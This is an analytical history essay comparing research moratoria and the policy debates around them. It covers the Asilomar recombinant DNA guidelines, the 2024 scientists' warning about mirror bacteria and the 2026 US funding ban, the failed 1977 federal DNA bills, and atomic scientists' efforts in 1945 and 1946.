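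The two kinds of containment multiply each other's effect. If a researcher spilled a million bacteria of an EK2 strain, the expected number of survivors would be at most 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or about one survivor per hundred spills, and good physical containment makes spills rare. The calculation assumes that the strain's defects are reliable and that nobody uses the wrong strain, but it gave scientists and officials a figure they could negotiate over.

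Critics have long complained that Asilomar reduced genetic engineering to a question of laboratory safety. Yi describes how Mertz and scientists of her political generation worried about eugenics, military uses and the treatment of disadvantaged people, and how little of this entered the technical debate. One participant later regretted that the meeting had done almost nothing about the influence of big business on universities. The complaint is fair, but the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Molecular biologists could settle in a few days which virus belonged in which kind of laboratory, but they had no special authority over who should benefit from genetic engineering and no reason to expect that they would agree about it.

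### How grants gave the rules force

The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, assigned each class of experiment a combination of physical (P) and biological (EK) containment. Putting genes from an animal virus into *E. coli*, as Mertz had planned, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The guidelines also banned several kinds of work, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

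NIH could do this without a new law because it already decided which biologists received its money and on what terms. Researchers had to assess the risk of their experiments, and their universities had to set up committees to check that the laboratories were suitable. A university that let a researcher break the rules could lose its funding. This was a serious threat to academic biologists, many of whom could not run a laboratory without federal grants.

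But there were few inspectors, and competition was intense. Yi points to researchers at UCSF who broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, and doubts that anybody was effectively regulating the technique in those years. The breach is good evidence that scientists were willing to take risks when a valuable prize was close, but weaker evidence that the guidelines had no effect, because nobody can count the experiments that researchers redesigned or never attempted.

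The larger gap was privately funded work. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Several companies promised to follow the guidelines, but NIH's penalty was withdrawing grants, which did not affect firms it had never funded. Congress soon considered bills that would cover both public and private research, though by then Berg and others were retreating from their original warnings.

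Fifty years after Asilomar, federal biosafety policy still generally does not cover privately funded research, except when it involves certain listed organisms and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The guidelines have probably lasted longer than anyone at Asilomar expected. NIH did not put forward a draft replacement until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the rules to all biohazards and easing them for low-risk research.

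### What mirror bacteria are

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. Handedness affects how molecules fit together, so an enzyme that cuts up a normal protein usually cannot bind to the mirror version. The body therefore breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which makes them promising as drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) treats these molecules as not a major concern.

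A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built entirely from mirror molecules. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, but scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, while other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. If those researchers succeed, somebody could use the same method with mirror molecules. The hardest part to make may be the ribosome, which builds proteins and consists of more than 50 proteins and several folded strands of RNA. Estimates of the time needed to make a mirror cell generally range from ten to 30 years.

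Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It first has to detect them, using sensors that fit the molecules of ordinary microbes but might fit mirror molecules badly or not at all. In vertebrates, a weak first response also means a weak second one, because immune cells have to chop up an invader's proteins before they can direct the production of many antibodies against it, and mirror proteins resist chopping. A mirror bacterium that found enough food could then multiply inside its host with little to stop it.

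Mirror *E. coli* should be able to grow on nutrients that have no handedness, since ordinary *E. coli* grows well on these alone. It could not digest most of what living things are made of. Outside a host, mirror bacteria would have few natural enemies, so slow growth would matter less. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and amoebae might be unable to digest them.

### Why the builders gave up

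Ireland (2026) notes in *Danger in the mirror* that scientists writing in *Science* had already warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life. The US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million in 2019 to researchers who hoped "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public bodies in China and Europe also paid for work in this direction.

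Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was trying to make a mirror cell. She told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool", because success would have created a second tree of life. Kevin Esvelt, who studies the risks of biotechnology at MIT, took his concerns about the work to Open Philanthropy, which funds research on threats to humanity. The foundation brought Adamala and others attempting to make mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. The group spent weeks searching the literature for a reason to dismiss the danger. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," said the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper. "And we failed." Adamala gave up the goal in 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024).

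Knowledge from other fields seems to have changed the builders' minds. A chemist who can make a mirror protein has no particular reason to know how a plant detects bacteria. The plant biologist Jonathan Jones at first thought the discussion sounded like science fiction. Each specialist could spot a missing defence in one kind of organism, but the case for a global catastrophe appeared only when they combined what they knew.

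In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues disclosed that most of them had started as sceptics and that some had long aimed to create mirror bacteria. They recommended against creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They said that research with that goal should not be permitted and that funders should announce they would not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA. They asked for no new limits on other research into mirror molecules.

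They took almost the opposite view of containment from the scientists at Asilomar. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient absent from nature, much like an EK2 strain, but evolution or human error might undo this dependence, and another laboratory could deliberately remove it. Immune systems and predators can control an ordinary bacterium that escapes, but they might not control a mirror bacterium, so even one survivor in 100 million might be too many.

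The 38 signers had read the same literature and discussed it with each other, so an outside review is stronger evidence than the number of signatures. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. David Relman had signed the original article, but the committee's review was independent of it.

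### The case against a halt

Some scientists, including David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. In *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*, he told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects drug-resistant germs and diseases that jump from animals to people to be a much greater threat.

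His point about immunity is serious because nobody has tested an immune system against a mirror bacterium, and nobody can without making one. The *Science* article relies partly on experiments in which whole mirror proteins failed to trigger reliable antibody production. Those results and Perrin's may both be right, since a body could respond to some mirror molecules and miss others. Ireland complicates the question further by noting that immune systems also identify cells by their surface sugars, which already vary in handedness between species.

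Perrin's point about antibiotics is a weaker objection. WHO also expects a few existing drugs to work and thinks chemists could develop more. Doctors could give these drugs to patients, but nobody could treat every forest and wild animal. To answer the ecological part of the warning, a critic would have to show that mirror bacteria could not survive and spread outdoors, but Perrin's examples concern infections.

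Another objection is that a halt could stop too much research. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China has made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genes into RNA, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against letting fears of mirror life stop research on mirror-image molecules. Adamala and colleagues had not proposed to stop most of that research. The two sides disagree much more about the mirror ribosome, which could make mirror drugs cheaply in a test tube but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell.

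The disagreement is easier to follow with a simple inequality. Forbidding a piece of research is worthwhile, on average, if

p × H > B

where p is the probability that the research leads to a catastrophe, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and B is the benefit lost by forbidding it. For a mirror bacterium B is small, because chemists can make the useful molecules without one, and H might be a large part of life on Earth. Even somebody who agrees with Perrin that p is low could support a ban on those terms. For a mirror ribosome B is larger. And p is lower too, because somebody would still have to take the further steps to a living cell. Doubts like Perrin's could therefore decide the question for ribosomes without making much difference to the organism itself.

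Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 article and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, wants the red line for research drawn well before the final step, because a line just before the catastrophe leaves no room for mistakes. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers narrow red lines to broad global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow line could satisfy both men if it were drawn in the right place, but scientists have not agreed where that is.

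### What funders and governments had done by late 2026

Funders could act without settling the question of ribosomes. Ireland reported that by February 2026 several American funders had refused to support work aimed at creating mirror life or had told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. One of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, explained its refusal in a November 2025 statement. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

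International bodies used stronger language but had less power. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but it can only advise. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, convened an international group to propose policies. Its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists several of the original signers as members. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not at least declared a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life, which he considered a simple request.

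The United States then went further than any of these, barring federal funding on 20 July 2026 for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways (United States Government, 2026). The first of these, according to a footnote, "includes creation of mirror organisms". Researchers must immediately halt any federally funded project that may fall under the ban and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and universities have until January 2027 to set up review bodies.

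The scientists' reversal probably led the government to add the footnote on mirror organisms to a policy that was already coming. President Trump had ordered a crackdown on risky pathogen research in May 2025, after years of argument about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and that order would have led to new rules even if nobody had thought of mirror life. The order explains the footnote much less well, because the same government had paid for work towards mirror cells in 2019, and nobody had published a thorough assessment of the risks before December 2024. The policy gives no reason for the footnote, so a draft or memo citing the *Science* article would make the link much more certain.

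The article also explains funders' behaviour better than the 1992 warning does, although the two are hard to compare. Mirror cells were a thought experiment in 1992, but by 2024 chemists had made many of the parts, so funders might have paid more attention to any competent warning, whoever signed it. It probably helped that people who had wanted to build the cells changed their minds, which also removed the applicants most likely to ask for money. The long technical report probably helped too, because officials could cite its reasons when refusing a grant.

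Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured tighter controls on dangerous pathogens, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to frighten researchers away from infectious diseases in general. Both criticise the policy as a whole more than its clause on mirror life. Huxiu also reported that no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life. The American ban covers funding and does not mention the mirror genomes and mirror proteins that the scientists had also wanted to restrict.

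### How the two halts differ

The gene-splicers gave up more by stopping than the mirror biologists did. Mertz lost a good chance of being the first person to clone a gene, and Berg's laboratory lost its lead in a technique that would soon be worth a fortune. But they were only postponing the work, and Asilomar gave their colleagues a way to resume it. The mirror biologists renounced their goal indefinitely, but it was at least a decade away and had few practical uses, and they could still work on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells. Their smaller sacrifice is easier for others to copy. It is also somewhat weaker evidence of danger, because people need less compelling reasons to give up a distant ambition than an experiment that is ready to run.

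The number of laboratories differed even more. In 1974 only a few could clone genes, but Mertz's discovery had made the method so simple that hundreds more could expect to learn it and had excellent reasons to do so. A permanent halt would have needed constant policing. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers still pursuing mirror bacteria. They estimated that a determined effort to speed up the work would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, far more than an ordinary research grant, so a handful of large funders could block most attempts by refusing to pay for them. The cost may fall as drug research makes mirror molecules cheaper, which is one reason the signers wanted controls on the later ingredients as well as on the finished cell.

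In both cases, public funders controlled nearly all of the work when scientists asked for a halt, but their control extended only to recipients of public money. NIH dominated American biology in 1976 but had no authority over Genentech. Under the 2026 policy, universities with federal money must report dangerous work that they pay for from other sources. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and they risk only their chances of getting such money later. The government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research would take further legislation. Until Congress passes it, a company that raised a billion dollars privately could try to build a mirror bacterium without breaking the terms of any federal grant.

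## How withdrawn warnings weakened the case for a federal DNA law

In 1977 Congress came close to imposing the same gene-splicing rules on companies such as Genentech as on universities such as Stanford. While the bills were in committee, several scientists who had called for caution in 1974 announced that they no longer saw much danger, and no bill ever passed. Their change of mind probably helped to stop the law, but Congress had other reasons to hesitate.

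### What the bills would have done

At the start of 1977, most people who followed the subject expected a federal DNA law. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes a forum at the National Academy of Sciences that March where protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" and everyone assumed there would be a law and argued about what it would contain. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, had only just lifted its own moratorium, and other cities were considering restrictions. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, a news report from that August, says that many researchers preferred a single national rule to dozens of local ones and urged Congress to write it. A committee of federal agencies also recommended a new law in March, after finding that no existing law would cover everybody.

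Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts introduced the government's bill, S. 1217, on 1 April and then rewrote it. His version set up an 11-member national commission with power to license laboratories, regulate their work and send in inspectors. Six of the members had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research, according to Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories*, published in The New York Times that summer. Senate staff expected the commission to employ 50 inspectors and cost about $3.6 million in its first year. A scientist who broke the rules could lose the laboratory's licence and pay up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article in Reason at the time.

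The main House bill, H.R. 7897, came from a subcommittee chaired by Paul Rogers of Florida and was milder. It left regulation to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which included NIH, with advice from a 17-member committee. Most members would come from outside recombinant DNA research, though they could still be biologists. Local committees could carry out the inspections. Cities and states could keep a stricter rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. Scientists feared that Kennedy's version would let local governments make their rules as strict as they liked.

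Both bills would have used the NIH guidelines as the safety standard. Zimmerman, a House staff member, insists in the background paper *The Recombinant DNA Act* that nobody in Congress ever seriously proposed a different one. The dispute was over who would enforce the guidelines and whether biologists would be a majority of those interpreting them.

### Who changed their minds, and when

Some scientists opposed a law without withdrawing any warning. Maxine Singer, who had helped to start the debate in 1973, wrote to a congressman in January 1977, just after her first testimony on the subject. She said new legislation was unnecessary because the guidelines already gave good protection against dangerous molecules escaping (Singer, 1977). Her claim that the precautions worked was much less awkward for supporters of a law than a claim that the danger had been small to begin with.

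Roy Curtiss made that claim in April. He had accepted the moratorium in 1974, and at Asilomar he had proposed weakening the K-12 strain of *E. coli* to make it safer. The National Library of Medicine records that he later decided gene-splicing in K-12 was harmless and asked for looser rules. He presented his evidence in a letter to Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, and circulated many copies.

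Curtiss did not conclude that all regulation should stop. He sat on the NIH committee revising the guidelines. In May the committee drafted a narrower definition of recombinant DNA, which left out most combinations of genes that species already exchange in nature. Curtiss estimated that this would remove about 75% of the paperwork. In early June, Curtiss (1977) also discussed the definitions in the congressional bills. A narrower definition would have made even Kennedy's bill much less burdensome.

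Later that month, 137 specialists at the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, part of the series of meetings that had produced the 1973 warning, signed a protest to Congress against the Kennedy bill. At another Gordon Conference, 140 of the 164 biologists present signed a similar protest, which complained of "prior restraint" on research. Most of the 277 signers had never issued a warning, so they are better described as counter-experts than as scientists who withdrew one. Their number was impressive, but they knew much the same evidence, so their signatures did not amount to 277 separate judgements.

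James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had a warning to withdraw because he had signed the 1974 letter. His *In Defense of DNA* appeared in The New Republic on 25 June 1977. He also called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair published by Distillations. But he already thought himself a "jackass" for having signed by the Asilomar meeting of February 1975. Most of the safety evidence came later, so his change of mind is little indication of how persuasive that evidence was.

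Paul Berg took longer, and in a television interview in March 1977 he declined to say whether he regretted the 1974 letter. By September he was preparing a joint statement with several of the other signers saying their view of the risks had changed strikingly. Berg (1977) sent four versions of the statement to Daniel Nathans, one of the letter's 11 signers, on 13 September. The archive holds Berg's *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation* (1977) with Nathans's handwritten edits.

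On 17 October one of the 1974 signers wrote a letter opposing the House bill and explaining that three years of experience had changed the writer's assessment of the risks. Whole phrases match Berg's September drafts, so Berg either wrote the letter or supplied much of the wording for a colleague such as Nathans. Berg made his own view clear in a signed letter to Senator Harrison Schmitt, writing that his early concerns had "long been dissipated" and that society had more to fear from government intrusion in research than from recombinant DNA (Berg 1979).

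### The evidence they cited

The reassuring evidence was mostly about K-12. To cause the epidemic people had feared, K-12 would have to escape the laboratory, survive in people's guts, make them ill and spread from person to person. Evidence against any one of these steps was reassuring, and by mid-1977 biologists had evidence against several.

Stanley Falkow in Seattle and H. Williams Smith in England had tested whether a harmful gene was enough to make the K-12 strain of *E. coli* dangerous. They gave it a natural plasmid carrying a toxin gene known to work in the strain and fed the bacteria to animals, which did not fall ill. If that gene could not make K-12 dangerous, a random piece of fly or frog DNA seemed much less likely to do so.

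Ronald Davis of Stanford, another of the 1974 signers, tested whether altered viruses could survive in competition with ordinary ones. He inserted thousands of different pieces of yeast DNA into a virus that infects bacteria, then added a very small amount of the ordinary virus. As the mixture grew, the ordinary virus always crowded out the altered ones. An escaped recombinant organism would probably face the same competition, although it might win if something in its surroundings, such as an antibiotic, favoured the gene it carried.

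In June about 50 researchers, many of them experts on infection, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the risks of K-12. They heard that tests in human volunteers, including tests from a public health laboratory in London, supported the belief that the strain could not establish itself in the gut. On 14 July Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University reported to Fredrickson that the group had agreed unanimously that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

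Stanley Cohen's results concerned a different fear, that biologists were crossing a barrier that nature had never crossed. He found that the enzyme EcoRI could cut and join DNA inside living bacteria, just as it did in a test tube, so some supposedly new combinations might have been arising in nature all along. But his results did not show that this happened often, and Berg's drafts admitted that researchers needed to learn more about how frequent and widespread such exchanges were.

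Together these findings were good grounds for relaxing the rules on K-12 but weaker grounds for having no law at all, because a law would also have covered other microbes, animal viruses and whatever biologists learned to do next. Much of the reassurance came from knowledge that existed before the moratorium. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted more experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

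### Why Kennedy withdrew

The October letter came too late to explain Kennedy's decision to withdraw S. 1217. Berg heard on 13 September, the day he sent his drafts to Nathans, that Kennedy was withdrawing the bill. Kennedy now wanted to extend the NIH guidelines to industry for one year, during a study of whether legislation was needed.

Berg told Nathans that the joint statement might no longer be necessary. Norton Zinder, another signer, wanted to hold it back until the situation was clearer. Berg hoped that a National Academy of Sciences committee that had "reluctantly" supported a law would change its position, and that "even Rogers might back off" in the House. So the signers were timing their announcement for its effect on Congress. The statement could still be sincere, but its publication date is a poor guide to when they changed their minds.

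The earlier reversals came soon enough that they could have influenced Kennedy. His office had five months to hear of Curtiss's letter and about two to read the Falmouth findings, and the Gordon Conference signers had written to Congress directly. But universities and scientific societies were lobbying hard over the same months, which makes the effect of the reversals difficult to isolate. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis biologist and former president of the American Society for Microbiology, and scientists from several other societies met with Kennedy. The leaders of more than two dozen groups agreed on principles for legislation. Lobbyists then tried to delay the Senate vote until after the August recess, and one of them openly hoped that the bill would "fester awhile".

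They had practical reasons to dislike Kennedy's version even if the research was risky. It put non-biologists in the majority on the commission, gave lay people more say on local committees, and bypassed HEW, the department that universities already dealt with. G. Willard Fornell, writing from the University of Minnesota's patent office, also preferred HEW as the overseer, apparently for the same reason as most universities. His *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) does not mention K-12 bacteria in the gut.

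The lobbying and the reversals were also hard to separate, because the lobbyists used the scientists' new evidence. Halvorson argued that four years of experiments had made bacteria either less dangerous or no more dangerous than before. Without the reversals, universities would still have objected to the commission, but Kennedy could have replied that the people who invented the technique were afraid of it. By September he could no longer say that about several of the most prominent ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy*, a book review very critical of the researchers, credited their campaign of reassurance with making him withdraw, though critics of a lobby have a motive to describe it as powerful.

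The reversals explain less of what happened in the House. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, by a journalist who covered the period, attributes the failure partly to animosity between Rogers and the chairman of the full committee, Harley Staggers. Zimmerman blames a flood of amendments on minor procedures and scientists who misunderstood administrative law. He was one of the staff who worked on the legislation, so he had some reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that the bills were bad. The quarrel between the chairmen cannot fully explain the failure either, because within months the two men agreed to sponsor a bill together.

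Fear of conflicting local laws had persuaded many scientists to ask for a federal law, but it then divided the law's supporters. Universities wanted Congress to override local rules, while environmental groups wanted cities to remain free to set stricter ones. Kennedy's retreat did not settle that argument.

### The uncertified plasmid

A breach of the guidelines soon revived the case for a law. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved the plasmid in January, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, as the rules required. Cook-Deegan accepts that Ullrich first broke the rule by mistake. But people in the laboratory knew by 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, and Ullrich did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid,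 and in May his superiors announced the success to the press without mentioning the first attempt.

*Science* reported the breach on 30 September, shortly after Kennedy's retreat. The experiment had endangered nobody. The plasmid it used, pBR322, was safer than the one that replaced it, and NIH certified pBR322 that July. But the affair embarrassed anyone who thought scientists could police themselves. William Rutter, the head of Ullrich's department, had telephoned NIH's deputy director about the plasmid in March, but the deputy director forgot about the call until October. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines had one official and one assistant, who usually kept no record of telephone calls.

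Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned Fredrickson, Rutter and Herbert Boyer about all this on 8 November. He warned Rutter and Boyer, the two UCSF scientists, that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. Fredrickson privately called it the most hostile and embarrassing hearing he had yet faced. He decided that NIH would have to abandon self-regulation unless it got a mild federal law that overrode local rules within six months. He had read Curtiss's evidence and the Falmouth findings and thought the research was safe enough to continue, but he had lost confidence that researchers would follow the rules.

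By December he was discussing a compromise with congressional staff, and in early 1978 Staggers and Rogers prepared a much smaller bill. It would have extended the NIH containment rules to all public and private work for two years, with inspections and a $5,000 fine for violations. A commission would study the long-term uses of gene-splicing but have no power to regulate. Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill as the most promising solution so far.

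The difference between this bill and Kennedy's probably best shows what the withdrawn warnings achieved. Congress could no longer easily justify a permanent licensing commission for work that many of its original critics now thought harmless. The reversals did much less to weaken the case for making companies follow the same rules as universities.

The smaller bill failed too. Zimmerman had predicted that its clause on local laws would cause the fiercest debate. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* concludes that Congress was too divided, with some members wanting strong penalties, some trusting scientists and others deferring to local governments. Stevenson's plan for another bill in 1979 prompted Berg's letter to Schmitt.

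### Were the scientists protecting their own work?

Critics noticed that the scientists had lost their fear of gene-splicing just as the government proposed to regulate it. The Harvard Crimson reported that Stanford's biochemists held about $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA, and Harvard researchers more than $500,000. Careers were also at stake. Wallace Rowe, a member of NIH's advisory committee, described the position of young molecular geneticists as "You're dead if you don't do it." *Dealing With Experts*, by Science for the People, a group of radical scientists and activists, cited pending patent applications from Stanford and the University of California.

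The charge has some force, because scientists who splice genes have an interest in declaring the work safe. Withdrawing a warning is somewhat embarrassing, but it may free their laboratories from years of paperwork. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a scientist would declare the work safe with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.6 if it is not. The declaration is then only 1.5 times as likely if the work is safe, so a listener who thought there was a 50% chance of safety should raise that to 60%. By the same reasoning, the 1974 letter deserved more weight than the retreat from it, because its signers were giving up experiments they wanted to do.

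But listeners did not have to rely on the gene-splicers' word. The infection experts at Falmouth had less to gain from looser rules, and anyone with the right laboratory could repeat the feeding experiments. Later evidence also supported the scientists. The National Library of Medicine found that three decades of research had not accidentally produced any new epidemic pathogen. None appeared even after NIH relaxed most of the rules and far more laboratories took up the technique, so strict containment could explain only the first few years.

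That record shows that their prediction about safety was right, but it does not establish their motives or resolve objections that went beyond laboratory safety. Berg had little patience with critics who raised such objections. He complained to Schmitt that sensationalist journalists, environmental groups and "demagogic scientists and politicians" had taken over what should have remained mainly a scientific issue.

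### How NIH relaxed the rules

The scientists' change of mind could influence the guidelines more directly than any law, because people like Curtiss helped write the guidelines. The advisory committee began revising them in January 1977, before his letter, and presented a complete new draft that September. Public hearings and a review by HEW then took more than a year. The 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, so every proposed change looked like a retreat. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters suggests that the threat of a new regulatory agency may also have slowed the revision. If he is right, the bills kept the old rules in force longer, even though none passed.

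The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments that the committee now considered harmless, lowered the containment required for others, returned much of the responsibility to universities, and included a procedure for further changes. In exchange, HEW Secretary Joseph Califano added more members from outside science to the advisory committee. He also asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private companies, which gave Congress one less reason to pass a law.

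In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar supported proposals to abolish the advisory committee they had once asked for and to make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee and kept the rules binding, but he continued to loosen them. By about 1982 NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to the institutions where the research took place. Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most.

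## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1954: scientists whose government could overrule them

The biologists of 1974 could suspend gene-splicing experiments themselves, and the agency that funded them soon wrote the rules they had asked for. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had much less control over their invention. The US government owned the laboratories, the uranium and the finished weapons, and anyone who described them to outsiders risked prosecution. A physicist with second thoughts could leave, as Joseph Rotblat did, or try to persuade officials in private. Some were heard at the highest level of government, but officials could reject their advice without the public knowing that anyone had given it.

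### The attempt to prevent the bombing of Japan

Leo Szilard wanted an American bomb because he feared a German one. In 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons. By the spring of 1945 Germany had lost the war, and Szilard, then at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, had begun to worry about what the United States would do. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, but failed to persuade him, according to *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*.

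In June Szilard joined a committee of seven Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics and Russia probably had uranium. The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. The committee believed that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan might ruin the chance of one, because other governments would hardly trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning.

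The committee recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement was unlikely, Franck and his colleagues thought even a demonstration might be unwise, because it would start the arms race five or six years before the United States could have a substantial stockpile.

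Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save.

Compton also sat on the Scientific Panel that advised Stimson's Interim Committee on atomic policy, with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, the four wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed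 its support for using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Three of the four panel members had Nobel Prizes, as Franck did, so officials could easily find respectable scientific support for going ahead.

Szilard then tried to reach the president. In a draft petition of 3 July, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" (*On July 4, 1945*). His covering letter (Szilard, 1945) told colleagues that if they kept silent, they would have less excuse than the Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. He softened the request over several drafts, probably to win more signatures. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked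 him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which allowed General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, to hold it until 1 August. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Seeing it might not have changed much, because Truman could have claimed that he had already met Szilard's main condition. On 26 July the Allies had published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, without mentioning the atomic bomb or the emperor's future, and the Japanese government had publicly dismissed them.

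The National Archives hold two undated lists, apparently from late 1945 and 1946, that divide the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date a signer's employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published their contents, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. His suspicion is reasonable, but the lists do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

### What the scientists won in 1946

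After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control the bomb in peacetime. The War Department's May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have set up a part-time commission, allowed serving officers to hold its top posts, and imposed long prison sentences on scientists who breached secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it. Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey testified against it, and younger scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge formed associations and went to Washington to lobby.

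This time the dissenters could make their case to newspapers and Congress, and they won much of what they wanted. Truman dropped his support for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival one. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, gave control to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made up of five full-time civilians. It also created a General Advisory Committee of scientists, and a Joint Committee of Congress to oversee the AEC.

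The May-Johnson bill would probably have passed quickly without the scientists' campaign, but the scientists were not alone in opposing it. White House officials disliked the bill, partly because it gave the president little control over the commissioners, and government lawyers drafted much of the alternative. Most of the campaigners also had no earlier position to abandon, so their success is better evidence for the influence of organised lobbying than for that of public reversals. The campaign also failed to win openness. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear materials, and the new law allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets in order to harm the United States.

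The scientists also influenced the American plan for international control. Oppenheimer was the main scientific contributor to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who became the AEC's first chairman. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would then not have to judge whether a country's mine or enrichment plant was peaceful, because merely having one would be a violation. The Acheson-Lilienthal report admitted that nations would need considerable time to adopt such a plan and even longer to carry it out.

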